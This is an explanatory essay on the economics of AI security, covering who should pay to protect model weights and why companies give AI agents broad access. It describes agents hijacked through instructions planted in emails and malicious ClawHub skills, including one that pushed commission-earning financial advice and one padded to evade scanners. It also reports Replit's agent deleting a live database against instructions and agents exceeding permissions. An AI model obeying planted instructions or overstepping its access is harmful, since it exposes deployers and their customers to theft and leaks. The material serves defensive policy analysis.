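Earlier partnerships between governments and companies offer only limited guidance. Governments usually paid for the technology from the start and could write security requirements into the contract, but private companies already own the frontier models. Gekker and colleagues also note that such partnerships often need contracts of more than twenty years, while a model may be outdated within months and a new administration may cancel the budget.

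Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should subsidise a company with $131 billion on hand. A binding rule would make the company build the first programme in the example at its own expense. The case for public money is stronger for the later, more expensive layers, where nearly all the benefit goes to the public, and for things no company can buy, such as counterintelligence. If the government pays through contracts, it also gets a service for its money and has a reason to check the security it is paying for.

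Liability would make developers pay for the harm that follows a theft. In theory this is the neatest remedy, since a company that expected to bear the whole $50 billion would buy both programmes in the example voluntarily. In practice, a victim would have to discover the theft, trace the harm to the stolen model and persuade a court that the developer had been careless. If that worked one time in ten, the company would expect to pay only about $4.5 billion of the $45 billion that falls on outsiders. That would still justify the first programme but not the second. The harm from a large enough disaster would also exceed what the company could pay. Gekker and colleagues mention a milder version, which protects companies from liability if they can prove good security. This would give companies a reason to let auditors in.

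### The case against putting the government in charge

Ladish wanted the government heavily involved, but he also listed the dangers. Agencies that would have to protect developers have failed to secure their own data. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. If AI researchers needed clearances, they would fill in much the same forms, and a foreign state that stole the forms could identify researchers to blackmail.

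Most of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, which pay more than the government can. Officials also know less about AI systems than the people who build them, and government procedures are slow. Ladish worried most about a government having exclusive control of an extremely powerful technology. Governments have abused such power before, and he thought any partnership would need ways to hold the government accountable.

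Anthropic also warns in its filing that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let companies in less regulated places move faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). A company about to sell shares has to list every such risk, but this risk is also an argument for lighter regulation. The competitive objection is stronger against rules that slow research than against rules on security, because an American lead is worth little if a foreign competitor can steal the model, however fast the research goes.

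People disagree about centralisation for similar reasons. Ladish thought that fewer projects would be easier to defend, since each additional company gives attackers another target. Belfield proposed a joint project of the United States and its allies, with frontier training at a few heavily guarded sites. In the earlier calculation, one target with a 30% risk is much better than three with a combined risk of 66%. But merging the projects would also put the most valuable secrets in one place, and whoever controlled that place would have no competitor to keep them in check.

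The danger of concentrated power comes mainly from government ownership or control of the models. Officials who audit a developer's defences, or test them with attacks every few months, need access to its systems but no control over what it builds. Binding security levels would give officials more power over a company, though still less than ownership would. A government could begin with audits and use the results to decide whether the companies need subsidies, stricter rules or a secure government site.

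## Incentives of the organisations that deploy AI agents

Only a few companies have frontier model weights to protect, but any business can deploy an AI agent for itself or its customers. A wholesaler, for example, might be deciding whether to connect an agent to its email, files and payment system. Each permission lets the agent do more work from the first day, but also gives more access to any outsider who hijacks the agent by planting instructions in an email. Such an attack may not happen for years, if ever.

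### Three permissions

The figures in the table are invented and based on a 2% chance each year that somebody hijacks the agent. Each row shows what one permission adds to those above it.

| Permission | Staff time saved a year | Company's loss in a hijack | Other people's loss in a hijack | Company's expected loss a year | Everyone's expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $60,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
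| Files | $40,000 | $500,000 | $3 million | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Payments | $30,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |

Connecting the agent to email is worthwhile even if the company counts everyone's losses. Most of the money a thief could take through payments is the company's own, so its incentive there is roughly right, even though payments look the most frightening. Its incentive is wrong for the files, which hold customers' records. Access to them saves the company $40,000 and costs it an expected $10,000, so it grants access. But its customers bear another $60,000 in expected losses, so the total expected loss exceeds the saving.

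The company could instead let the agent open only the folder of the customer it is dealing with. Suppose this narrow design keeps $35,000 of the benefit, cuts both the company's and its customers' losses to a tenth, and takes ten days of engineering at $1,000 a day. In the first year, the company gains $24,000 from the narrow design and $30,000 from the broad one. After subtracting customers' losses, the narrow design produces a net gain of $18,000 and the broad one a net loss of $30,000. The company picks the broad design because it gains $6,000 more, even though this leaves the company and its customers together $48,000 worse off than the narrow design would.

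The engineering is a one-off cost, so after three years the narrow design would be slightly ahead, even counting only the company's own gains and losses. But a manager who has to show results this quarter won't wait three years. And if the risk of a hijack is 2% a year, there is a 90% chance that five years pass without one.

### What access companies grant

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same choice in real companies. The post calls it "understandable" that early deployments put features before security, since executives want to show a return on their AI spending. Often the fastest way to get an agent running is to give it a permanent key with broad access, or an employee's own login. Standard tools can already issue credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a task needs.

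Giving an AI agent permanent access to data is dangerous even if nobody manipulates the model. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The thieves did not need to manipulate the chatbot, because customers had given it permanent access to their accounts and anyone holding the tokens had that access too.

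Giving each agent its own narrow access takes work, and many companies avoid it. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security staff. 27% of respondents said that setting up and maintaining an agent's login took four days or more, and another 32% didn't know how long it took. 43% said their companies run agents under shared accounts, and 31% under a human user's identity (respondents could give several answers). An agent logged in as the head of accounts has all of that person's access, and the logs may not show which of them took an action. Nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need, and only 22% said they applied their access rules to agents very consistently.

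Responsibility is also scattered. Security teams decide how agents get access at 28% of the organisations and software developers at 21%, while 9% have no clear owner for the decision. Sometimes employees grant access themselves. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 16% of workers said they had shared logins and passwords with AI tools.

Companies that sell access controls pay for most of these surveys, and they have no reason to make the situation look good. The Cloud Security Alliance, which ran the survey Baron reports, says that the vendor Aembit financed it and helped write the questions, and that 228 people answered.

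Another survey's results conflict in a way that is harder to attribute to its sponsor. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the vendor Cequence and the analysts EMA. In it, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only a third enforced least privilege. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some never reviewed, as SecurityBrief UK reports. In the same survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% reported measurable harm to the business. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which covers a survey for a different vendor, reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their permissions. The 65% and 53% figures count trivial cases, such as an agent opening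 the wrong folder, together with serious ones.

A columnist in SC Media cites an incident rate of 76% among organisations that gave AI systems too many privileges, against 17% among those that applied least privilege. Careful companies probably differ in other ways too, and may run fewer agents, so narrower permissions alone would not account for the whole difference. Even half of that difference would be a large benefit for a few days of engineering.

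### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Three organisations can prevent an agent from being hijacked or limit the damage. The developer trains the model to resist planted instructions. The application maker, which turns the model into a product, chooses the agent's tools and decides how far a customer can restrict them. The deployer grants the agent's permissions. After a loss, each can argue that one of the others should have prevented it.

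The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment sent to NIST, that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which somebody allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. This suggests that the deployer is responsible, which is fair if the product offers narrower permissions. But if, for example, the deployer can only give the agent access to a whole mailbox or none of it, the application maker is at least as responsible.

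Contracts usually leave the loss with the deployer. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a business customer to about a year's fees. If a wholesaler pays $20,000 a year for an AI agent and loses $1 million, such a clause would let it recover 2%.

The bank may not owe anything either. Under the American rules for business transfers, a bank that followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can generally treat a payment as the customer's own, even if nobody authorised it. An agent using the company's credentials passes that procedure.

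Insurance may not cover losses from a hijacked agent. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Courts have also disagreed about whether computer fraud policies apply when a fraudster tricks an employee instead of breaking in. In 2016 one American appeals court ruled that the oil company Apache was not covered after its staff redirected supplier payments to a fraudster's account. Two years later another ruled that the software company Medidata was covered after its staff wired $4.8 million on receiving faked emails. A hijacked agent resembles both a break-in and a deceived employee, so a company can't be sure it is covered without asking its insurer.

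Outsiders who deal directly with the company have some protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. People whose records leak are worse off, because they usually have to prove harm, and someone whose data has leaked several times can seldom show which leak a fraudster used. New European rules will let people claim against the makers of defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026 without proving carelessness, but the rules cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data, not money stolen from a business.

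The deployer generally bears the loss when money is stolen, while its customers bear much of the harm from leaked data. This pattern made the file permission attractive to the wholesaler.

### A marketplace without the usual checks

The wholesaler might also install an add-on so that its agent can do something new, such as tracking prices. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, has a marketplace for add-ons called ClawHub. These add-ons, known as skills, consist largely of written instructions for the agent.

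In early 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 claimed to need another program first, and that program stole passwords from Macs. FDD cites a larger count by Koi, with 824 malicious skills out of about 10,700.

Operators of software repositories and phone app stores have dealt with malicious uploads for years. Phone app stores check publishers' identities and scan apps before listing them, and phones limit each app's permissions. ClawHub started with little of this. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. Skills also had no permissions of their own. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so its author can act through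 every account the agent is logged in to.

ClawHub added automatic scanning after the February reports, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills there that the scanners had not blocked. The author of one had added 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. Another skill told the agent to recommend financial products through links that earned its author a commission, and the author could change the products after installation. A scanner looking for malicious code can easily miss such a skill, because its code only downloads a list of products and the harm comes from the advice. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi, but OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

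The password thieves were an older problem than the dishonest adviser, and somebody reading the installation instructions could have caught most of the 341. But a marketplace attracts users with a large catalogue, every check slows the catalogue's growth, and the users, not the operators, lose their passwords. ClawHub's operators put off the checks until the harm was public, much as the wholesaler puts off its ten days of engineering.

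### When accepting the risk is sensible

A deployer may reply that every business takes risks, and that a company waiting for a perfectly safe agent would never use one. The table supports this for email and payments, where the benefits exceed everyone's expected losses. Narrower designs also have drawbacks that a few days of engineering cannot remove, as CaMeL's failure on open-ended tasks showed.

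The reply holds when the company itself would bear most of the loss, could survive it, and knows what access it has given its agents. Companies often don't meet the last condition, which leaves them unable to weigh the risk they are taking. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives, and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do.

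Whether the organisation could survive a loss depends more on the worst case than on the average. FDD recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that identifies the outcomes an organisation cannot allow, traces the paths that lead to them, and redesigns the system to remove those paths. For the wholesaler, the worst case might be an agent that empties the company's bank account in one night. The payment system could block payments to a new account until an employee has phoned the supplier, and could cap the total paid each day. With both rules enforced outside the model, connecting the agent to payments becomes an ordinary business risk, comparable to giving a junior clerk a company card.

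This reasoning does not cover the customers' files, because the customers have not agreed to the risk and get little of the benefit. Losses can also hit many companies at once, as they did through Drift. An insurer can spread the cost of unrelated accidents over its policyholders, but a flaw in one popular agent may affect a large share of them in the same week.

### What would change the decision

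Safe defaults would be the cheapest way to change the wholesaler's choice. If the agent came with access limited to one customer's folder, the wholesaler would save the $10,000 of engineering. It would then gain $34,000 from the narrow design in the first year, compared with $30,000 from the broad one, so it would choose the narrow design out of self-interest.

Application makers can add safeguards quickly when they have a reason. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. The incentive is weaker before an incident, because buyers can quickly see which of two agents does more but can't see which would leak less. NIST's specialists observe that, at least for consumers, the "secure path" also has to be the easy path.

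NIST has been working on voluntary common rules for agents, which are mostly unfinished. It launched an agent standards initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). That month it also asked companies how they identify agents and control their access, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) told a workshop in May that a separate request about agent security had drawn more than 500 responses.

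Those responses will inform an "overlay", which adapts the government's general catalogue of security controls to agents. NIST lists separate versions for single agents and for groups of them. In May it planned to publish a draft for predictive AI in the summer and then turn to agents, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST's preliminary draft profile from December 2025 applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The work is useful, but companies are granting agents access now, and FDD complained in March that federal agencies were too.

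The most practical guidance so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). It recommends least privilege, a list of permitted network connections and a way to shut agents down quickly. The agencies also ask operators to tell affected parties and the government when an agent gets out of control. They wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but say it may also apply to deployers.

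The guidance has a gap that affects the wholesaler. The agencies count an action as a control incident only if nobody instructed it, and a footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If an email hijacks the wholesaler's agent, the guidance therefore classes this as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the new advice on notifying people mainly covers other cases. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is hard to dispute, since every practice in the guidance is voluntary.

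Buyers can make voluntary standards binding by writing them into contracts. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on agents may shape procurement requirements, checks on suppliers and what regulators expect of the firms they supervise. FDD wants federal agencies to buy only agents with no more autonomy than their task requires, and to demand a list of each product's components. A supplier that builds narrow permissions for the government has little reason to withhold them from other customers.

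FDD also proposes a national centre for sharing reports of AI incidents, which should record how the harm spread as well as how the attacker got in. Nobody currently knows whether the yearly chance of a serious hijack is 0.2%, 2% or 20%. Insurers need such figures to set a price, and without them they tend to exclude a risk or charge everyone the same.

With better figures, insurers could give a discount for narrow access or refuse cover without it. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication. But an insurer charges only for what its policyholder might have to pay. If the wholesaler owes nothing when its customers' records leak, the premium won't include their losses of $60,000 a year. The wholesaler would choose the narrow design in the first year once it expected to pay a little more than a ninth of its customers' losses.
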